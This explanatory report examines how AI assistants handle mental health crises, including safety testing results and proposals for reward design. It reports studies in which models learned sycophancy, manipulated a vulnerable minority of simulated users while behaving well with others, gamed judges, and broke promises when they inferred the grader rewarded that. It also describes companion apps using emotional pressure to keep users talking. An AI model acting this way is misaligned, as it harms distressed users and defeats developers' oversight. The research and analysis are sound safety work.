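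Unlike a crisis line, an AI assistant generally can't send help. This difference affects few conversations, since fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line conversations bring a response from emergency services or police, according to *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, but those few are likely to include the most dangerous ones. Some people may prefer that an assistant can't send anyone. Jazz, a young adult in that study, felt able to share more by text because the counsellor couldn't find out where they lived and send someone.

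Some specialised chatbots do have human staff. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) describes one called Sona. After each conversation, a separate language model reads the transcript and raises an alert if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. A clinician then assesses the risk. The service can therefore follow up, which a general-purpose assistant usually cannot do, but nobody intervenes during the conversation.

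### Memory and return visits

An assistant may remember earlier chats, so a person doesn't have to explain everything again. It could also notice that someone who mentioned poor sleep last week now sounds hopeless. Crisis lines often lack this history, and even Open Up could lose track of a user who switched from home to school internet.

Return visits are hard to interpret even with better records. Someone may open ChatGPT ten times in a day for help with a spreadsheet and once because they feel desperate. Vecchione and colleagues point out that apparent overreliance may mean a person's other sources of support have failed, much as Helen Timson's frequent calls to Samaritans may have reflected need.

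The content of the chats is also only a modest guide. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked 187,093 conversations to their users' answers on a depression questionnaire. The researchers warn that predictions based on the language may be too weak to justify screening people through their private chat histories.

### People who used an assistant in a crisis

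Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults of the most memorable time they had turned to an AI assistant during a mental health crisis. About a third said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone.

Of the 53, 42 (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill the assistant had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative and 16% went to sleep. One person called the assistant a "life-saving bridge" that had kept them going until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

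None of the 53 participants reported contacting a helpline, even when the assistant kept recommending one. One frustrated participant, who went to bed without calling, said the assistant "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This fits both the crisis line finding about early redirection and the ResourceBot results.

The study can't show how often assistants help. Its participants came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and people with good experiences may have been more willing to respond. There was no comparison group, and some participants would presumably have called their therapist or slept even without the chatbot. Only four described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Half of the ten authors also worked at Microsoft, which makes the assistant Copilot.

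Some people in these accounts acted on the advice they got, which is encouraging for collaborative problem-solving. But the researchers didn't have the transcripts, and they didn't compare assistants that worked through a problem with assistants that only listened. That is one reason to grade this finding uncertain.

A larger survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), covered 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they didn't want to burden others. People in all groups reported benefits, but those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying on AI more, and getting more replies that made harm easier, than those who hadn't.

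This doesn't prove that assistants treat suicidal people worse. People with suicidal thoughts probably raise dangerous subjects more often, which gives an assistant more chances to reply badly. They may also rely on it more because they need more help.

People with more acute problems were also less likely to want the assistant to escalate to crisis services. If a company followed only user preferences, its assistant would therefore be less likely to refer the people who might need it most. Their reluctance is still a good reason for the assistant to ask what they fear before recommending a crisis line again.

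### Heavy use and loneliness

Even if each conversation helps, heavy use could leave someone with less human company. The best-known evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

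People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But they didn't randomise how much time people spent, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then chatted more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the team registered in advance, which were about voices and topics.

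Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours each night. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have been due to the season. But people randomly assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for about 40% longer than those assigned to type, which shows that design affects use.

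A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

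The heaviest users didn't benefit most from stopping, though they should have if minutes of use caused the loneliness. People with older accounts did benefit more. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. An assistant may therefore displace small everyday contacts even for people who don't use it as a friend.

The trial has weaknesses of its own. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have made an effort to see friends because they knew. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants also used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Losing the assistant might have a very different effect on someone in crisis with nobody else to talk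 to.

Other studies of AI companions have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an experiment in which people felt less lonely right after talking to a chatbot than before, on average over a week. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and the word games were more habit-forming.

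These results can all be right. Chatting with an assistant might bring relief for an evening but gradually replace some contact with people, just as a crisis call can ease someone's distress without ending their suicidal thoughts. The trials give some reason to worry about this displacement, but they don't show how many minutes of use would be harmful.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

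Staying with someone is useful only if the assistant keeps responding safely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its safety training could degrade in long conversations. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

Newer research suggests that conversation length is only part of the problem. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write conversations about everyday tasks such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user also gave five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. All five came in message 21 in one version, while in the other they came one at a time, for instance when the user apologized for being slow after a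 bad night's sleep.

The table shows how often the reply to message 21 met the standard that the support workers had set.

| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread across the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. Four of the models seem to have responded to the immediate request without considering the earlier remarks together. This matters particularly for assistants because so many users come with a practical task. It also hinders collaborative problem-solving, since a plan that ignores half of what the person has said is unlikely to be good.

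Despite the models' low scores, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations where the signs of distress were spread out, though the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the safeguards that companies build into their apps. They didn't test whether a model more sensitive to distress would pester people over one bad night's sleep.

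In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations after up to 200 turns. The 49 models they tested became worse at identifying the suicidal statements as the conversations got longer, while eight clinicians had an F1 score of 0.86 at both the start and turn 200.

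Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models did better than the clinicians at turn 200. In further tests of 12 top models, the content of the earlier conversation, not its length alone, explained the decline. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost accuracy in the therapy transcripts but much less after adversarial material. Recognising a suicidal statement is only part of what an assistant has to do, and the study didn't test what the models would say next.

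Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, examined replies from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao. They took each assistant through eight five-message conversations in which suicide risk rose. The assistants recommended suitable real-world help in time in 12 of these 24 ordinary conversations. When the researchers put the same messages into one prompt and told the assistant to consider them all, the assistants did so in 21 of 24 cases.

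The instruction, which an ordinary user wouldn't add, may account for much of the improvement. The gap was largest for Doubao, and there was no gap for ChatGPT. This doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.5's poor result in the everyday conversations, because Liu and colleagues tested a newer model in its normal app, and their users eventually disclosed acute risk, which is much harder to miss than scattered hints.

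OpenAI has tried to address the problem with short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats when there is a serious safety concern (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes that could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

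Most of this evidence comes from scripted tests, but *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 10,000 real sessions on Ash, a mental health app. Clinicians confirmed that the app's separate safety classifier had missed 45 sessions involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 42 of them, the chatbot had still referred the person to 988. Two layers of protection therefore look reassuring, but people open Ash to talk about their mental health, so its chatbot is probably less likely than a general-purpose assistant to mistake distress for a passing remark.

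### Can warmth carry over?

The main objection to applying crisis line findings to AI assistants is that a crisis line's help may depend on a person being there. A volunteer who stays up at night to listen has chosen to give a stranger their time. An assistant can say what a volunteer would say, but the user knows it gives up nothing to do so.

The difference between a human listener and an AI assistant may matter most to people who believe they are a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues discuss a theory of suicide in which that belief contributes to the desire to die. A counsellor who listens willingly for an hour gives the person some evidence against it. An assistant is easier to confide in because the person doesn't risk burdening anyone, but for the same reason it can't show them that another person is glad to help, so their belief could remain unchanged.

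Vecchione and colleagues argue that feeling understood does not replace a therapist's professional accountability or willingness to challenge patterns that keep someone distressed. The mental health experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed considered human connection essential in a crisis. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, thought human connection was more worthwhile because it was harder than turning to ChatGPT.

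Peart and colleagues note that people in controlled studies have rated AI replies as more empathetic than replies written by humans, and more supportive than therapists' answers. Human counsellors don't always come across as warm; texters have complained about scripted replies.

Believing that no person is listening can even help people open up. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who thought they were talking to a person.

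These studies are good evidence that an assistant can write kind replies and that people may be more open with it. They don't settle the objection, because a high rating for a written reply doesn't show that the reader feels less alone a week later. But they do support adopting the parts of crisis line practice that depend on wording and attention, such as responding to the details of what someone has said.

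Warmth can also cause problems in an assistant. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 11 models that endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating others. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to flatter and agree with users, especially when users disclosed something vulnerable. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, respondents ranked honesty above warmth.

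Researchers could test the objection more directly by giving all participants the same replies but telling only half the participants that a person was writing. A week later, they could ask whether people felt less of a burden. They would have to recruit people who weren't in crisis, because it would be hard to justify deceiving someone who was.

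## How could an assistant be trained to stay engaged?

Before crisis line research can guide an assistant's training, someone has to turn it into behaviours that a person or a program can score. Staying engaged means continuing to respond to what a person says after they disclose risk, while leaving them free to go. An assistant rewarded only for responding may become hard to leave. Researchers have already trained models to give emotional support over many turns, and the models' scores rose sharply, but the training mostly used simulated people. Choosing what to reward is probably the hardest part, because models tend to learn ways of scoring well that help nobody.

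### Six behaviours to train

| Behaviour | What a grader could check |
|---|---|
| Answer what the person said | The reply picks up a specific detail and does more than repeat it |
| Ask about risk plainly | If there are signs of danger, the reply asks directly about suicide |
| Ask one question at a time | The person has only one thing to answer |
| Offer a human contact without withdrawing | The contact comes with a response and an invitation to go on talking |
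| State limits early | Once the subject turns serious, the assistant explains that it can't send help |
| Accept a goodbye | The reply is short and warm, and raises no new topic |

The evidence for these behaviours varies. Highly rated conversations on the Childhelp hotline contained more specific replies, and Dutch crisis chats in which the counsellor redirected the person early tended not to help. The rule about asking one question at a time has the least research behind it. The argument for it is practical, since someone who gets three questions at once can answer the easiest and skip the one about suicide.

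The behaviours can also conflict, as when a person in immediate danger says goodbye. A cheerful farewell would then be a serious mistake. The assistant should ask once whether they are in danger now, repeat how to reach someone who can help, and then let them go.

### A poor reply and a better one

Suppose someone has spent half an hour working on a job application with an assistant, then writes, "Sorry, I can't concentrate. I got turned down again today and I keep thinking everyone would be better off without me."

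A poor reply might be: "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. You're brave for sharing that. Have you talked to anyone? What usually helps you cope? Are you safe? Please call 988. Take care of yourself."

A better reply might be: "Being turned down again, after all the work you've put into this, sounds really painful. The application can wait. I'm an AI and can't send anyone to you, but you can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a person, and you can keep talking to me either way. When you say everyone would be better off without you, are you thinking about killing yourself?"

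The poor reply could go to anyone because it never mentions the rejection or suicide. It also asks three competing questions, and "take care of yourself" sounds like the end of the conversation. The better reply asks one question, at the end, so the person knows what to answer. It offers texting as well as calling, since many people prefer to text. A clinician might reasonably wait to give the phone number until the person has answered.

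Suppose the person replies, "No, nothing like that. My sister just got home, I'm going to talk to her." A good answer is, "I'm glad she's there. I hope the talk helps." An assistant that wrote, "Before you go, there's something important I've noticed about you," would be competing with the sister for the person's attention.

### Four ways to train the behaviour

| Route | Input | Output | Main weakness |
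|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | A description of good behaviour | Replies that a model has graded or revised against the description | Good principles don't guarantee good behaviour |
| Counsellor demonstrations | Example conversations | A model that imitates the counsellors | It also imitates their stock phrases and hurried endings |
| Expert comparisons | Pairs of replies, with the expert's choice | A program that predicts which reply experts would prefer | Experts disagree, and one reply doesn't show how a conversation ends |
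| Reinforcement learning with simulated users | Profiles of invented people and a way to score conversations | A model that scores well with those people | Real people may react differently |

Developers can combine these routes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

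Written principles are easy to write and easy for outsiders to inspect. Developers can also use them to set a better goal than refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions, which teaches a model to help as far as it safely can, for instance with a partial or general answer. But writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic model even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that it needs strong tests to check whether models meet its stated goals.

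Attempts to pass on counsellors' skills through demonstrations have had discouraging results. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models trained on supportive dialogues, some of them synthetic. With simulated users, the four models scored between 29 and 40, while an ordinary model without that training scored 59. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and may have been built on weaker models, so the dialogues may not explain the low scores. Two newer methods that added written reasoning to the examples scored 57 and 58, still no better than the ordinary model.

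Expert comparisons let clinicians judge replies they might never have written. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, used pairs of replies and labels for whether each step of the model's reasoning was correct. They warn that reward signals for emotional support are unreliable. They also warn that reinforcement learning can make a model repeat itself, so they gave repetitive replies less weight.

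Experts can also write scoring guides for whole conversations, as more than 90 physicians did for OpenAI. Experts working with OpenAI later found that a new GPT-5 model gave 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations. That is encouraging, although OpenAI's advisers often disagreed about what counted as a good reply.

Ranking whole dialogues is a broader test than comparing single replies. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), three professional annotators ranked dialogues in which GPT-5 played the person seeking support. They preferred models that could combine several kinds of support in one message. Reinforcement learning itself raised the score for whole dialogues only slightly, from 32.3 to 34.6.

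### Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations could in principle teach an assistant to plan ahead, for example by asking a painful question early to make a useful answer possible later. Developers can't let a half-trained model practise on suicidal people, so another language model plays the user.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user updated a mood score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward. The 500 scenarios covered matters such as academic stress and conflict with other people, and each conversation lasted at most ten turns.

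They call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in mood through set reasoning steps. But a language model still determines how the imaginary person feels, so the reward can't be verified the way the answer to a sum can. The assistant was also told to improve a friend's mood or bring the relationship closer, and flattery could do either. Models trained without a step for thinking before each reply drifted towards stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you", which users of crisis text services have complained about.

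Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, track how upset the simulated user is and how willing they are to trust and engage with the model, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Besides a score for the final state, the model gets a reward for each turn:

turn reward = ½ × (fall in upset ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in willingness ÷ 100)

If a reply reduces upset from 80 to 70 and raises willingness from 40 to 46, the reward is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Scoring each reply identifies which ones helped, which a single score at the end can't do. However, willingness to engage is close to an engagement metric. The simulator might rate someone as less willing because they have got what they needed and want to leave.

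Bo and colleagues also reward changes in the user's state, but they weight comfort and guidance according to how agitated the user is. The table uses invented numbers to show how these weights can reverse the ranking of two replies.

| | Emotional gain | Cognitive gain | Reward when very upset (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Reward when calmer (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting reply | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
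| Reply that suggests a plan | 4 | 14 | 6 | 12 |

If one gain is positive and the other negative, the method weights both equally, at 0.5, so that progress on the favoured goal doesn't hide harm to the other. It measures the gains two turns after the reply, which worked better than measuring them after one turn or three.

This resembles the order that Cox and colleagues found in crisis chats, where listening came first and planning later. It isn't independent support for that order, because the researchers built the assumption into the simulated users, so a model that follows it will naturally do well with them.

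| Training study | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | −22.4 | +22.4 |
| Bo and colleagues | 58.9 | 79.1 |

The three studies use different scales, so the rows can't be compared. All three show that models can learn a great deal from simulated conversations, but part of what they learn may be how to please the simulator. In the study by Bo and colleagues, a separate measure of overall reply quality rose only from 2.28 to 2.74 out of 5 on the same test. It rose from 2.34 to 3.11 on a set of counselling dialogues from outside the simulator, which is better evidence, but that test didn't involve live users either.

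Simulated people may also be easier to comfort than real ones. *Empath* compared synthetic crisis conversations with real ones from Crisis Text Line and found similar overall emotional trends but differences in the finer patterns. Those patterns matter for teaching an assistant when to ask a question and when to wait. More elaborate simulations may help. *MICA* (2026), for example, uses one program to play the user, another to track and steer the user's state of mind, and a third to judge each reply.

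Even a good simulator has to include difficult users. Zhu and colleagues found that current models were good at supporting users and building rapport but struggled to hold a boundary under pressure. For example, an assistant may need to refuse dangerous information to someone who is angry and desperate, and still keep talking to them. The researchers count such a conversation as successful if the model holds the boundary, eases the user's frustration and leaves the conversation open, even if the user is still unhappy with the refusal.

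### What a departure forecast would teach

A developer could avoid the question of how a simulated person feels by rewarding replies that make the person less likely to leave. The Crisis Text Line forecaster, which estimates the chance of premature departure after each message, could supply the reward:

reward = forecast before the reply − forecast after it

A reply that lowered the forecast from 0.40 to 0.30 would earn a reward of 0.10. This design gives feedback on every message and needs no survey, but it rewards the assistant for keeping people in the conversation regardless of why they stay.

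Flattery would probably score well, because the forecaster's training data counted conversations as successful when texters had rated them helpful. Open loops might too. These are remarks that leave something unfinished so that the person has to come back for the rest, as when the assistant in the earlier example mentioned "something important" it had noticed. The forecast would rise once a person began to say goodbye, and any reply that delayed them could earn credit.

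Nguyen and colleagues counted an unanswered final question or a standard check-in message as a departure, which creates another loophole. If a developer applied that rule directly to an assistant's finished conversations, an assistant that never checked on silent users and asked no questions, including about suicide, would have a departure rate of zero even if every user had left.

The loophole is narrower if the developer uses the forecaster instead of the rule, because the researchers removed the last three messages from each training conversation. But perhaps counsellors who end with a question also ask more questions earlier, so the forecaster may still associate questions with leaving.

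Better labels wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose an assistant drafts ten replies, and the person's true chance of leaving is 30% after any of them. If the forecaster's errors are random and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the lowest of the ten forecasts will be about 15% on average, because the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. An assistant that picks the reply with the lowest forecast will therefore appear to have halved the risk when it is still 30%. Reinforcement learning would then make the assistant use more of whatever wording led the forecaster to underestimate the risk.

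### When models learn from approval

Companies have already seen problems of this kind when they trained models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Meta, where users can mark an assistant's reply with a heart and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a program to predict hearts, then trained versions of the assistant using those predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

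| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart as a closing gesture, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The models learned this pattern. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one published comparison, the user gave a greeting, and the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart was a farewell. In another, the user was unhappy, and the higher-scoring reply left out the other reply's closing question and offered a list of resources.

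An approval reward can therefore teach an assistant to end conversations too soon, whereas a departure forecast would encourage it to prolong them too much. Rewarding good endings carries a similar risk, because a model may learn to produce the words of a good ending without first helping the user.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how hard such effects can be to catch. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

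The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much. It does show that a test group's approval is poor evidence of safety when the model has learned to seek approval. *Position* (2026) argues that this is predictable, because a model trained on labels that reward affirmation learns not to distinguish comforting someone from endorsing their beliefs. Such a model could try to comfort a person who thinks their family would be better off without them by agreeing.

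*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment that trained models on ratings from simulated users, including some who wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. The models learned to give that encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward it, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everybody else.

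The researchers designed the exploitable ratings themselves, so the study can't show how common such users are. But developers should worry about a small vulnerable minority, because average satisfaction could be high while the assistant harmed the few people it had learned to treat differently. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change in behavior.

A model may also learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In some, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in others the preferences were reversed. The copies then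 had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. These were coding tasks, and nobody knows whether training for emotional support would have the same effect. If it did, an assistant might accept goodbyes promptly in tests and discourage them wherever it inferred that the company valued long conversations.

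### A reward for good endings

An alternative is to score the quality of the ending, no matter who starts it. For each conversation, a grader would check whether the assistant:

- responded to the specifics of what the person said
- asked plainly about any sign of suicide risk
- offered suitable human help and went on responding
- ended only when the person was ready, or left them free to return if they went quiet

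Checks that never became relevant would drop out. The score would then be:

score = share of relevant checks met − 0.5 × number of attempts to delay a goodbye

The minimum score would be 0, except that any serious safety failure would make it −1, whatever else the assistant did well. Asking the single safety question when a person in danger is leaving wouldn't count as a delay. These numbers are only a starting point.

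The formula does not include conversation length, but longer conversations can still earn more if the reward adds up a score, such as the user's mood, after each turn. If a user's mood stays at 60, ten turns earn 600 points and twenty earn 1,200. Adding up changes in the score avoids this, because a rise from 40 to 60 earns 20 points however many turns it takes. The turn reward used by Zhu and colleagues has this advantage, and so does a single score for each conversation.

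The override matters because in an ordinary weighted sum, a gain in approval can outweigh a loss in safety. Suppose a developer gives safety and approval a weight of 0.3 each. A reply that loses 0.2 on safety and gains 0.3 on approval changes the total by −0.06 + 0.09 = +0.03, so training would favour it. Han and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for their farewell problem, rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they haven't tested it.

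The next table shows how five invented conversations score under the departure rule and under the new formula.

| What happens | Departure rule | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| The person feels calmer and says goodbye, and the assistant accepts | Not a departure | 1 |
| The same, but the assistant delays the goodbye twice first | Not a departure | 0 |
| The assistant sends the better reply from the earlier example, and the person stops responding | Departure | 1 |
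| The assistant sends a stock hotline message and a farewell while the person is still explaining what happened | Not a departure | 0 |
| After a long, affectionate conversation, the assistant agrees that the person shouldn't tell anyone about their suicidal thoughts | Not a departure | −1 |

The departure rule penalises only the third conversation, in which the assistant did what it should. These cases favour the new formula because they illustrate the problems it is meant to fix. Training would push a model towards cases that the formula handles badly.

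### How a model could game the alternative

An assistant that puts people off before they mention anything serious can still score 1, because few checks become relevant. One remedy is to compare several replies to the same message. Bo and colleagues do this by returning the simulated user to the same state before trying each reply. An assistant would then gain nothing from steering towards easier conversations before that point, but it could still choose the reply most likely to end the conversation early.

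Another remedy is to train the assistant with simulated users. Real transcripts seldom show why a person left, but in a simulation the developer can decide in advance why each user might leave. One might have a bus to catch, another might feel better, and a third might leave only if the assistant ignored them. A grader given these reasons would penalise only the departures that a better reply might have prevented.

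An assistant could also learn to exploit flaws in the grader. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained against a small judging model learned to write overlong replies, repeat what the other speaker had said and ask unnecessary clarifying questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found other ways to exploit the judge. A stronger judge was harder to exploit, but it was too slow and expensive to use in training. An assistant trained to respond to specifics could similarly learn to mention one detail from each message without addressing it.

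Safety overrides have limits too. Williams and colleagues removed conversations from training when another model flagged them as harmful. This often reduced the harm, but a booking assistant that could no longer lie about failed bookings began talking users out of travelling. Mixing in general safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models scored better on standard tests, but the harmful behaviour remained.

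A penalty for delaying goodbyes could have the same result. A model that could no longer say "please don't go" might write, "Of course, go. I'll just be here hoping you're all right." No grader will have a complete list of such sentences, so people would have to keep reading sample goodbyes and adding new kinds of pressure to the checks. The model could also use the exception for safety questions to delay every goodbye, so the exception should apply only if there have been signs of danger.

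A developer could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to look for hidden reward-seeking. They would train one copy of the assistant on documents saying that graders reward long conversations, and another on documents saying that graders reward prompt goodbyes. If the two copies then treated departing users differently, the assistant's courtesy would depend on what it had learned graders reward.

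Nobody seems to have trained an assistant on this combination of rewards. Earlier studies support some of this approach, showing that models can learn from simulated conversations and that rewards for individual turns can improve the results. The penalty for delayed goodbyes, the hidden reasons for leaving and the particular weights are untested, as is the most important assumption, that an assistant with a high score would leave real people in crisis better off.

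### Whose conversations would the model learn from?

Real crisis transcripts would make demonstrations and simulated users more realistic, but they contain some of the most private things people write. An ethics board approved the Cornell researchers' project with Crisis Text Line, the service removed identifying details, and only the researchers had access. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on internal servers and removed the resulting files after the analysis. For *Adapting from Downturns*, the team again kept all the data away from outside language models. *Empath* adds a signed data-use agreement to similar safeguards. These precautions limited the researchers to models small enough to run on their own machines.

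Training a public assistant raises further problems. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text, and a story can identify someone even without a name. A public assistant also has a different purpose from the research, which *Adapting from Downturns* states is not meant to replace human counsellors with AI. A texter might be happy for a conversation to help train volunteers but object to its use in a commercial chatbot.

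Consent given at the start of a crisis conversation means little, because a desperate person will agree to almost anything to reach a counsellor. A service could instead ask a few days later, in a separate message that makes clear that refusing won't affect future help. The message should name the company and the purpose, and explain that withdrawing a transcript may be impossible once training has begun. Counsellors should have a choice too, since the transcripts also contain their words.

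Properly asking people for consent to use their conversations would make the training data less representative. Those who agree would probably resemble people who answer surveys, so the data would include few conversations that people left early. Developers could fill part of the gap with role plays by counsellors and people who have been through a crisis, since both groups can consent in advance and be paid. Synthetic conversations avoid most of the privacy problem, provided that the model writing them wasn't trained on private transcripts.

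The same standard should apply to an assistant's own users. Tapping a heart to thank the assistant for listening isn't consent to train the next version on a conversation about suicide.

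## How could success be checked without counting engagement?

An engagement metric is a count of use, such as minutes, messages or return visits, taken as a sign of success. Companies have these counts for every user at almost no cost, but the counts are very weak evidence of whether a person in distress got help. Distress ratings, expert scoring and follow-up surveys are better measures, but they cost more and each has different weaknesses, so a developer needs several of them.

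### The same count, opposite meanings

| What the log contains | A good explanation | A bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes, no goodbye | The person calmed down and rang a friend | The person felt brushed off and told nobody else |
| Ninety minutes | The person needed time to say what was wrong, then made a plan | The assistant agreed with everything and kept the talk going |
| Twenty visits in a month | The person is having a bad month and is also seeing a doctor | The assistant has replaced the friends they used to call |
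| No visits after the first | The person recovered or found other help | The person gave up on getting help, or died |

A target for more conversation time would reward the good and bad versions of the second row equally. A target for less time would be no better, since an assistant could meet it by giving everyone a hotline number and ending the conversation. Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR reported, would have looked like a satisfied ChatGPT user if judged by message count.

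### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

A company can also raise engagement against its users' wishes. The best evidence comes from companion chatbot apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular ones. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

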